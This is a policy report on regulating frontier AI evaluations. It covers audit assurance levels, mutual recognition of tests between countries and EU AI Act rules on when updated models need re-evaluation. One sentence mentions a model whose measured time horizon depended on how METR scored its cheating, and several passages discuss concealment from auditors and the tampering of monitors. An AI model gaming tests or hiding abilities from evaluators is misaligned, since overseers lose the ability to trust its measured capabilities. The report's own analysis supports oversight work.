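At AAL-1 (limited assurance), auditors examine one system. They can send requests to several versions of the model and switch its safety filters on and off, but they take most of the company's statements on trust. They can find obvious gaps in safeguards and dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, but they can't rule out deliberate concealment or abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal.

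At AAL-2, which provides moderate assurance, auditors see some of the model's internals, interview staff and rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. These audits can expose negligence and hand-picked results, but probably not sophisticated fraud or a secret training run.

At AAL-3 (high assurance), auditors have full access to every model and may examine any company process for several years. They can detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, but could still be fooled if somebody tampered with their monitoring systems.

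At AAL-4 (very high assurance), auditors assume the company may be trying to deceive them. They inspect data centres at short notice and check tamper-evident records from the hardware. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | Length | Who audits | Rough price | When feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
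|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | One or more accredited organisations | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several accredited auditors | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several teams with no shared dependencies | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

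Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The forecasts for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Two AAL-1 audits would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million, about as much as the cheapest AAL-2 audit. The AAL-2 audit would usually be better value, because both AAL-1 teams would have the same limited access and would trust the same statements from the company. Two AAL-1 audits would be better at catching a laboratory's own mistakes, such as the answer-extraction problem behind Singapore's low maths score.

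Deeper audits don't fully remove the need to count auditors and trials, however. The highest levels require several auditors, and AAL-4 also requires that they share no dependencies. A level doesn't indicate how many trials the auditors ran for each hazard. An AAL-2 audit could include just 50 requests about nerve agents, which would be too few to exclude a failure rate of 1%. A regulator that adopted the levels would still have to set a statistical requirement for each risk.

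### The case for a fixed number

A fixed number of evaluations is predictable. A developer that knows it needs two evaluations can book laboratories months before release, and the laboratories can hire staff to meet the demand. Officials can easily check whether the developer has complied.

A fixed number of reports is also hard to bargain down. A developer's lawyers can argue for weeks about whether a model is "new" or a result is "close" to a threshold, but not about whether the regulator has received two reports. This matters most when the regulator has a small staff and the release date is near. The policies that Stelling and colleagues examined suggest how much discretion companies keep when they write the rules themselves.

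A rule that requires a fixed number of evaluations gives a weak evaluation the same weight as a strong one. A developer that must produce two reports has an incentive to commission the quickest and cheapest that qualify, and those will probably use the same public benchmarks. The rule would also occupy scarce laboratories with models far below any danger threshold, while a model close to a threshold might need three evaluations and get only two.

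Companies can easily treat a required minimum as all they need to do. According to NPR, the companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company that hires just one has kept that promise, however many hazards its models pose.

No single number could suit every kind of AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that whether an AI tool needs independent verification depends on where and how people use it, and that findings shouldn't extend to a whole family of models. This is convincing for a hiring program or a hospital's scheduling tool, but less convincing for a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities, because attackers won't keep to the uses the developer intended.

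A regulator can keep most of the advantages of a fixed number by using it as a minimum for each serious risk and publishing the conditions that trigger more evaluations. When one of those conditions applies, the regulator should require a second evaluation unless the developer shows that it is unnecessary. Under the FDA's one-trial policy, by contrast, the official who wants more evidence has to justify asking for it.

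The minimum also needs a quality standard, or developers will meet it with the least thorough reports they can. California may provide an early example. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

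## Evaluation standards and mutual recognition between regulators

If every government sets its own quality standard, a developer may have to repeat much the same test for each of them. Regulators could avoid this by accepting one another's tests, which would free scarce laboratories for other work. But if ten countries accept the same report on cyber risk, the model has still had only one evaluation of that risk, and any mistake in the report affects all ten decisions.

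### Data, certificates and decisions

A regulator can recognise another country's data, certificates or decisions. Suppose a laboratory in Australia sends a model 3,000 requests for help making a nerve agent and gets no harmful answer, and the developer then wants to release the model in Canada.

- If Canada recognises the data, its regulator reads the laboratory's full report, counts the 3,000 trials as evidence and makes its own decision.
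- If Canada recognises the certificate, its regulator accepts an Australian body's finding that the model meets a standard both countries use. It doesn't recheck the trials, but it can still refuse the model for other reasons.
- If Canada recognises the decision, Australia's acceptance of the model is enough for a release in Canada.

A regulator that recognises another's test data doesn't have to repeat the tests. Recognising certificates also spares it most of the review, and recognising decisions spares it nearly all the work, but it gives up more control at each step. If it reads the full report, it may notice that the grading was too lenient, as automated grading often was in the institutes' joint exercise, but it can't tell this from a certificate.

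### What regulators have to agree on first

How much two countries must agree on depends on what they want to recognise.

| | To recognise data | To recognise certificates | To recognise decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Clearly described | The same in both countries | Every hazard that matters to either country |
| Method | Fully disclosed | Set by a shared standard | Good enough to trust unseen |
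| Threshold | Each country applies its own | Set by a shared standard | Acceptable to both countries |
| Evaluator's competence | Each country checks it | Shared accreditation rules | The first country checks it |
| Report | Full results | Certificate and its scope | Notice of the decision |

The hazard needs a precise description because "help with biological weapons" could mean reciting facts or guiding a novice through making a virus. The language used in testing matters too. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises discussions within the institutes' network, warns that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, so a Korean regulator can't assume that a model that refused harmful requests in English tests will also refuse them in Korean.

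The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. It says scoring should always follow the same criteria, but the instructions can differ from model to model if the goal is to find out the most each one can do. Two regulators could therefore accept tests with different instructions but should insist on the same scoring criteria.

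Regulators also need to know that the test covered the product their own citizens will use. The Network points out that companies can run the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can consider at once) or at lower numerical precision, which can change what the model can do. It asks evaluators to record the model version, the company running it, all relevant settings and the exact version of the test code.

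The Network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help with thresholds. Two countries can still share results without a common threshold if the report gives the number of trials and failures. A test of 3,000 independent requests with no failures excludes failure rates above about 0.1%, so countries with limits of 1% and 0.1% could both use the result. A third country with a limit of 0.01% would need about 27,000 more trials without a failure. It could count the original 3,000 towards its total, but not if the report only stated that the model had passed.

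Evaluators' competence is harder to standardise because few laboratories have a long record. The EU's planned scores for evaluators could help if other countries trust them.

According to UK AISI, the institutes agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, justify their choices and give enough detail for others to repeat the work, but they did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should provide enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

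### Which standards specify a test

Most AI standards describe how a company should manage its work, and a company can follow them without anybody testing its model for dangerous abilities.

| Document | What it specifies | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (Europe) | A management process | Published in July |
| prEN 18228 (Europe) | A risk management process | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (international) | A management process | Published in 2023 |
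| ISO/IEC 42006 (international) | Rules for bodies that certify such processes | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series (international) | Testing of AI | In development |
| NIST AI 800-2 (United States) | Good practice for automated benchmark tests | Draft released in January |
| Best-practice guidance (institutes' network) | Good practice for automated tests | Published in July |
| AEF-1 (evaluators) | Working conditions and conduct of evaluators | In voluntary use |
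| AILuminate (MLCommons) | A benchmark | Released |

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the standards for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first, which covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, checks and maintains its systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as a harmonised standard in force from October 14, 2026.

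According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard that the Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal carries a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. New standards can also reduce the number of outside assessments, because more developers of biometric systems will be able to do without a notified body as the set of standards becomes more complete.

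The rest of the set is far from complete. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, listed 18 published documents from the European AI committee and 35 in development. One draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the standards bodies' national members for comment in May. To save time, the two bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if the members' first response was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this measure as exceptional and temporary, with any remaining comments left for the next edition. A faster process seems reasonable when companies are waiting for the rules, but a foreign regulator might hesitate to rely on a first edition that leaves known objections unresolved.

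A few of the drafts deal with testing. One covers evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems, which should help a regulator judge whether a face recognition program identifies people correctly but won't help determine whether a general-purpose model can plan a cyberattack. Christoph (2026) points out in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the committee is working mainly on high-risk systems, not on the most capable general-purpose models.

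The joint AI committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC has published 44 standards and is developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify them. The committee has also published standards on the robustness of neural networks and is developing a series on testing AI. But its technical documents may not set a pass mark. One specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems gives no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system, according to its entry in the AI Standards Hub. That is sensible for a document that has to apply to every kind of AI, but two laboratories could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions.

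In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) writes voluntary guidance. Its draft AI 800-2 covers how to run and report benchmark tests, and NIST expects to add guidelines for other types of evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (August 2026) announced another draft, which users can adapt to anything from simple statistical models to AI agents. This flexibility lets more organisations use the framework but will make their results harder to compare.

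NIST has also found a way to turn its ideas into international standards. It publishes a "zero draft", collects comments and gives the text to the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC group. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than anyone else. One of these drafts covers testing and evaluation. If it becomes an international standard, American and European regulators could eventually refer to the same text.

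NIST has launched a programme that evaluates AI models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If developers haven't seen the questions, they can't train their models on the answers, so the results should be more useful to a foreign regulator than scores on a public benchmark.

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. The biology evaluator SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it asks developers for model versions without safety filters and discloses which versions it received. SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by keeping some of its tasks entirely private. If a model does much better on tasks that others have seen than on the private ones, the seen tasks may have leaked into its training.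 AEF-1 could help a regulator decide whose reports to trust, but it doesn't specify which questions evaluators should ask.

The Network's guidance is the closest thing to an agreement between governments on how to test. But it covers only automated tests that somebody else has already designed, and doesn't yet fully address agents. Members will now work on further best practices, especially for agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

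Christoph notes that AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve categories of hazard. Regulators in different countries could at least compare scores on it, but they would still have to decide which score is acceptable and whether a standard benchmark is enough to judge how a model would handle a determined attacker.

### Proposals for recognising AI evaluations

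*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposed mutual recognition shortly before the institutes' network first met in November 2024. Under the proposal, a model tested by one institute would gain credibility with all the others, which would save developers money and reduce bureaucracy. The article doesn't specify whether "credibility" means accepting the data or the verdict.

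*Safer together* also warns institutes against relying too heavily on one another for critical work, because a diplomatic dispute could end the cooperation. A country that had closed its biology team because a partner was doing those tests would then have nobody to test new models for biological risks.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed plan for the EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. It describes four levels of cooperation, from full collaboration to deliberate separation, and places mutual recognition of evaluation results under collaboration. The two bodies would also agree on who tests which systems, how to accredit the developers of evaluations and how to measure risk against a threshold, though each could still set its own thresholds.

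Thurnherr and colleagues propose keeping some tests separate, including pre-release evaluations of sensitive national security threats. Sharing those results more widely would give spies and hackers more places to steal them from. But a regulator deciding whether to accept a model needs these results. The proposed joint tests would mostly take place after release, when they could help a regulator withdraw a dangerous model but not prevent its release.

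The two bodies also have different powers. The AI Office enforces a law, while the British institute can't approve or ban anything. The EU could therefore recognise British data, but not British acceptance decisions, because there are none. By March 2025, the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation, so only the EU would have had evaluations to recognise.

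One of their cheaper proposals is to have both institutes interpret the same results separately when the method is uncertain. This could have been useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating. Regulators would get a second interpretation, but it would rest on the same measurements.

Christoph proposes something less ambitious than full mutual recognition. Regulators would agree only on what an evaluation report must contain:

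- the model version
- the evaluator's credentials and access
- the elicitation methods
- the statistics
- the hazards covered
- the known limitations

A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read a report written for the AI Office and decide whether it was good enough, without ordering the same test again.

A common form seems the most realistic of the proposals because it doesn't require countries to agree on how much risk to accept. It wouldn't improve a weak test, however, so each regulator would need staff who can tell weak tests from strong ones. Christoph also expects some resistance, because countries that want their own AI industry may prefer domestic testing, which builds local expertise, even when it costs more.

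For many countries, recognizing a foreign evaluation wouldn't replace a test of their own, because they couldn't run one. When Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from release as too dangerous, the British institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy. Other governments had to rely on the British report, American assessments or the developer's own account.

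A foreign test can help other countries even if their regulators never read it, because fixing the flaws it finds benefits everyone who receives the repaired model. CEPA reports that the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. But Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA he doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

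### Article 39 and audits across American states

The AI Act already allows a limited form of recognition. Under Article 39, a test body established outside the EU can do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Those requirements include independence, competent staff and confidentiality.

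An American laboratory that meets every technical requirement still can't certify a high-risk AI system for the EU unless the United States has signed an agreement that covers this work. The EU has recognition agreements with several countries for other products, such as telecoms equipment, but a laboratory allowed to certify radios under one of them can't use it to certify a face recognition system. The AI Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek agreements for AI.

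Article 39 applies only to assessments of high-risk systems, so it doesn't restrict who may test a systemic-risk model under the Code of Practice. The Code's definition of an independent external evaluator concerns ties to the developer, not location, so a developer can use a test by METR, which is based in California, without any treaty. The EU is therefore more open to foreign testers for the most capable models than for a high-risk system such as a face-scanning program, mainly because a notified body's certificate has legal force, unlike an external evaluator's report.

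Only Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, so American states have almost nothing to recognise from one another yet. The Illinois law defers to suitable federal rules but not to audits done for another state. California's rule against duplicate reports comes a little closer to mutual recognition, but it is part of a voluntary scheme.

If New York passed an audit law in 2027, a developer could probably hire one auditor to write a single report for both states. The auditor would have to cover every requirement in both laws, and the two attorneys general could still reach different conclusions. This would be recognition of data, which is probably enough for compliance audits.

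### One audit for five medical device regulators

Some medical device regulators already share audits. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States rely on a single audit of a manufacturer's quality management system. An auditing organisation approved by the regulators checks the company against the international standard ISO 13485 and the extra rules of each country where it sells. Each three-year cycle starts with a full audit, followed by smaller ones in the next two years.

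The regulators share the audit report, but each makes its own decisions. Canada requires the audit for most medical devices above the lowest risk class. The FDA accepts the report in place of its routine inspections but still does its own inspection when it suspects a problem. The regulators also supervise the auditors, partly by watching them work, so no regulator has to take a foreign certificate on trust.

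The programme has had two main weaknesses. When Canada made the audit compulsory in 2019, small manufacturers complained about the cost, because an audit for five countries takes longer than an audit for one, and a company that sells only in Canada gains little from meeting other countries' requirements. The second weakness is that the EU takes part only as an observer, so a company that also sells there still needs a European assessment.

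An AI regulator could copy most of this programme for audits of a developer's management, but couldn't use it as a model for safety evaluations, because the auditors examine how a company works and don't test whether its devices are safe.

### Security certificates and the cap on recognised levels

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and about 30 countries recognise the certificate under a shared arrangement. At the lowest of the standard's seven assurance levels, evaluators check that the product works as described. At higher levels, they examine its design and source code and try harder to break in.

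For years, members recognised one another's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general cap to level 2, with an exception for products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and test activities that experts from several countries write for one type of product.

The cap fell because higher levels depend more on the evaluators' judgement. Two laboratories evaluating a firewall at level 4 could look for different weaknesses, so products with the same certificate hadn't necessarily received equal scrutiny. A profile specifies what every laboratory should test. Some European countries continued to recognise each other's certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards, where their laboratories had long worked together on methods of attack.

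AI evaluations have the same problem. Regulators can easily recognise a foreign 500-question benchmark with fixed grading. They learn more about determined attackers from a month of expert red-teaming, but the results depend heavily on who did it. If AI regulators copied the general cap, they would recognise each other's shallow tests and repeat the deep ones, which are the most expensive. Following the profiles would work better. Experts from several countries could write a shared test plan for one hazard, such as help with nerve agents, and set the minimum number of trials, the evaluators' access to the model, the elicitation methods and the scoring rules.

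Profiles take time to write, and AI models change faster than security products. A plan written for chatbots could be out of date once developers release agents that run laboratory equipment. The plan would need frequent revision, and evaluators should have time set aside for attacks that it doesn't mention.

### Aircraft certification before and after the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators came closest to recognising one another's decisions. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first. Foreign authorities then "validate" that approval and issue their own certificates, often after closely examining only some parts of the design. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, the EU and the United States relied heavily on each other's findings.

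The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) soon validated it. The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

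The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked to assess it independently. The foreign authorities had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so several approvals rested largely on the manufacturer's own analysis.

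Other regulators quickly became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment of the Boeing 737 MAX. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021, after its own review and test flights. Canada also set its own conditions. EASA has since looked more closely at safety-critical parts of American designs, although the two authorities still recognise much of each other's work.

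Mutual recognition is a strong reason not to count approvals as separate evaluations, because an AI model accepted in five countries may have had only one real evaluation, and that one may have depended on what the developer told the evaluator. Evaluators should therefore state in each report which findings they measured themselves, which they took from the developer and which they took from another authority. A foreign regulator could then check the claims that nobody outside the company has tested.

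EASA needed to look closely at MCAS, the one new system on the 737 MAX that could overpower the pilots. It could have repeated thousands of routine checks without learning anything about MCAS, so the crashes don't show that every authority should repeat every test.

### Whether fewer duplicate tests would mean better ones

Supporters of recognition argue that countries could afford deeper tests if they stopped repeating one another's. *Safer together* makes this argument, and Thurnherr and colleagues add that each institute could specialise in what it does best.

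Regulators could remove some waste by sharing data. Suppose five countries each commission a test of 600 requests about nerve agents and see no failures. Each can exclude failure rates above about 0.5%. If they used different requests drawn from the same range of tasks, tested the same version of the model and shared the data, all five could exclude rates above about 0.1% without running more tests or giving up any decisions.

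None of the proposals explains how to make anyone spend the savings on deeper tests. A developer that avoids four evaluations will probably keep the money. A regulator that wants deeper tests would have to require them, for example by accepting a foreign report on one hazard only if the developer pays for a test of something the report didn't cover.

The main objection to mutual recognition is that one regulator's error would spread to all the others. The next table shows how much this risk depends on what countries recognise. It assumes five countries, unrelated errors, and tests that miss 20% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones.

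| Arrangement | Tests | Unsafe model accepted somewhere | Unsafe model accepted in all five | Safe model kept out of a given country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country tests and decides alone | 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 5% |
| One country tests and the rest follow | 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Developer tries countries in turn until one accepts, and the rest follow | 1 to 5 | 67% | 67% | Almost 0% |
| Two countries test, and a warning from either counts everywhere | 2 | 4% | 4% | 10% |
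| All five test, and any warning counts everywhere | 5 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 23% |

The objection is right that recognising another country's decision carries a risk. When four countries follow the first, the chance that all five accept an unsafe model rises from almost nothing to 20%. But separate decisions don't offer much protection if the harm crosses borders. If a model accepted in one country can help someone build a weapon to use in another, the most important figure is the chance that at least one country accepts it, which is 67% when each decides alone.

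Two tests with shared warnings do much better than five separate ones, and they free the cost of three tests for other work. They also raise more false alarms than a single test, so a warning from abroad should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic ban.

The 4% figure also depends on the two tests having unrelated errors, which is less likely if a shared standard makes both laboratories follow the same test plan. Regulators should therefore standardise the report, the minimum effort and the evaluator's qualifications, but encourage evaluators to use different tasks and tools. Christoph similarly argues that a common reporting format is compatible with diverse methods.

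Another objection is that developers would seek out the laxest authority, as in the table's third row. This is a serious danger if regulators recognise each other's decisions, since a country that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to be lenient. If regulators recognise each other's data instead, the developer gains less because each regulator can reject a weak report. The developer could still commission tests in five countries and send only the most favourable report to each regulator. To prevent that, countries would have to share their registers of planned evaluations, so that a test begun in Singapore would also be on record in Brussels.

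Thresholds also reflect national values, so not every difference between countries is a mistake. One country may accept more cyber risk to get faster medical research, while another may worry more about political manipulation. This is a good reason for each country to make its own decisions, but a weaker reason to reject foreign data, since a measured failure rate doesn't depend on how much risk a country will accept. But values do affect which hazards evaluators test, so a country with unusual concerns will have to commission some tests itself.

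Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. The United States has used a classified process to benchmark models since June 2026, as CEPA reports, and allies without access can't check its methods. Britain is better placed than most because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Position* (2025) also argues that outside evaluation works only if both the developer and the evaluator can keep some information private, and that current methods give evaluators particularly little protection. If ten regulators receive a laboratory's test questions and one regulator leaks them, developers could train their models on the answers.

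According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends being as open as possible but withholding details such as dangerous datasets and ways of getting round safeguards. That works if the regulator can judge the test from the rest of the report. If the whole method is classified, a foreign regulator can recognise only the verdict, and it has to do so for the hazards where a mistake would kill the most people.

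Regulators could check a secret test without seeing the questions. An allied government could prepare ten models, some with a known dangerous ability and some without, and ask the secret laboratory to identify the dangerous ones. A good score would give the ally a reason to trust the laboratory's next result. Ten models would give only a rough estimate of the laboratory's error rates, and the ally would need to repeat the exercise as models and methods changed.

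## When an updated model needs a new evaluation

Regulators that rely on a test, foreign or domestic, need to know which version of the model the laboratory tested, because their acceptance rests on evidence about that exact version, the baseline version. Developers may change a model many times while it is on the market. Requiring a new evaluation after every change would leave laboratories time for little else and lead developers to put off useful repairs. But if changes never required one, a developer could get a cautious model accepted and then make it dangerous.

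### What can change

| Change | Example | What the earlier evaluation may no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer trains the model on more chemistry | What the model can do and how often it refuses |
| New system prompt (standing instructions that precede a user's first message) | The developer tells the model to refuse less often | How often it refuses |
| New tools | The model can now search the web or run programs | What it can do with outside help |
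| More computation per answer | The model reasons ten times longer before it answers | Its best performance on hard tasks |
| Altered safeguards | The developer loosens a filter on questions about nerve agents | How often harmful answers reach users |
| New use | An employer starts ranking job applicants with a chat program | Whether anyone tested for the relevant harm |

Of these six, only further training necessarily changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A regulator that checked only whether the weights had changed could miss the other five.

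An update can matter even if it doesn't change the model's weights. In the institutes' joint exercises, different instructions seemed to raise a model's score a lot on a reading test but made no significant difference on hacking tasks. So the kind of change doesn't reliably predict how much a model's behaviour will differ.

Some changes to a model can't affect its behaviour, and a regulator can safely ignore them. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the examples of storing the model in a different file format or running it on different chips, provided its answers stay identical.

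### One update to test the rules on

Suppose a regulator accepts a general-purpose model in January, after an outside laboratory has sent it 3,000 requests for help with nerve agents and received no harmful answer. In April the developer trains the model further on scientific papers, using 2% as much computation as the original training, and adds web search, but leaves the safeguards unchanged. A program that another company built on the model to rank job applicants also receives the update.

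EU law has different tests for the hiring program, for the developer's own updates and for changes that another company makes to the model.

### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The hiring program is a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the test is whether it has undergone a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system went on the market, that meets two conditions:

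- The provider (the Act's word for the company responsible for the system) did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while *Recital 128* also covers changes that "may affect" it. The recital's wording is more practical because a provider often can't know whether a change has affected compliance until it has retested the system. But a recital only helps to interpret the law, so a provider could insist on the article's narrower wording.

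In the example, the program still ranks job applicants, so its purpose hasn't changed, but its compliance may have. The extra training could shift how it ranks men and women, and with web search it could start using information about applicants that it finds online. Unless the hiring company planned for such updates in its original assessment, the update is probably a substantial modification.

Even so, the new assessment would be another self-assessment, with no outsider involved.

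The assessment can also build on earlier tests. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, which doesn't require companies to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification didn't change. This would work well for the hiring program if its makers could tell which aspects were unchanged. That is hard with a language model, because training it on one subject can affect its answers about others.

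### Cases from hiring, hospitals and offices

Schnurr wrote his paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as part of a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. His main example is a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change to the program | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance and attendance data, and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Likely, if the original assessment did not anticipate this |
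| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear; it affects more people but has the same data and functions |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear; accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear; the risk may change although the code and training data do not |
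| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which significantly affects accuracy | Depends on what the original assessment anticipated |

In unclear cases, a measurement would be more useful than a label such as "routine retraining". The retailer could run the old and new versions on the same applications and compare their impact ratios, the measure New York City uses for hiring tools. A drop in the ratio for women from 0.85 to 0.70 would be a reason for a new evaluation, even if the retraining was routine.

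Another of Schnurr's cases shows how an update can cause problems in a system that nobody changed. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. A third monitors patients on the ward and uses the same estimate to set its alarm thresholds, which are looser for low-risk patients. The fourth uses the ward system's output to help allocate beds.

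The vendor of the risk estimator then recalibrates it on newer patient data, under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This change is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system's thresholds were set for the old scores, so the ward system may now raise the alarm too late for some patients. Evaluators who tested the risk estimator alone would see an improvement, and they would have to test the systems together to find the problem.

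A general-purpose system's purpose can change without any technical change. If a company builds a tool on a chat system to filter CVs, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it less clear whether this happens when the company's personnel staff only ask a general office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. The same uncertainty applies when university teachers use such a system to draft exams and sample solutions but grade the students' work themselves. An agent that can plan and use tools might start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. General-purpose systems also lack an original conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose to compare the new use with.

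Developers also often test updates on real users before the official release. They may send some customers' questions to the new version, give selected companies a private preview, or put the model on a public comparison site. The Act exempts testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It sets out a procedure for such tests of high-risk systems, but apparently none for general-purpose models. If regulators read the exemption broadly, many people could use an updated model before its evaluation is due.

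Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, as European regulators have done for medical software. He also warns that too broad a definition would discourage companies from improving their systems. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on classification in May and June. The Commission had not yet published its guidance on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote.

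### The developer's own updates

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a general-purpose model as the same model throughout its lifecycle. The lifecycle starts with the large training run that gives the model its general abilities and includes anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. The April version is therefore legally the same model as the January version.

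This doesn't mean that the January evidence still holds. The developer of a systemic-risk model has to assess its risks throughout the lifecycle, and the European Commission's Code of Practice makes this duty more specific. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code gives these examples:

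- One of the conditions under which the developer said its justification would no longer hold has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
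- New developments have cast doubt on the earlier evaluations or materially improved the available methods.

If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The April update involves further training and a new tool, so it would need an assessment if the effect is material. The developer judges whether the effect is material, and may have to test the model to judge this properly.

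The last example on the list covers models that haven't changed. If evaluators discover a much better way to bring out dangerous abilities, an earlier evaluation that found none loses much of its value.

### The one-third test for other companies

If another company had made the April update, it would in principle have become the provider of a new model only if the update significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. An update that took 2% is far below this threshold, so the company wouldn't have to evaluate anything as a provider.

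A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original training took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold based on that figure is a third of it, or about 1.7 × 10^26. The 2% update took 10^25 operations, which is far below that threshold but three times the fixed one. The update would therefore count as a new model only if the company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it.

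The European Commission chose computation because companies can estimate it fairly easily and it grows with model size and the amount of data. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which protects the many small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes.

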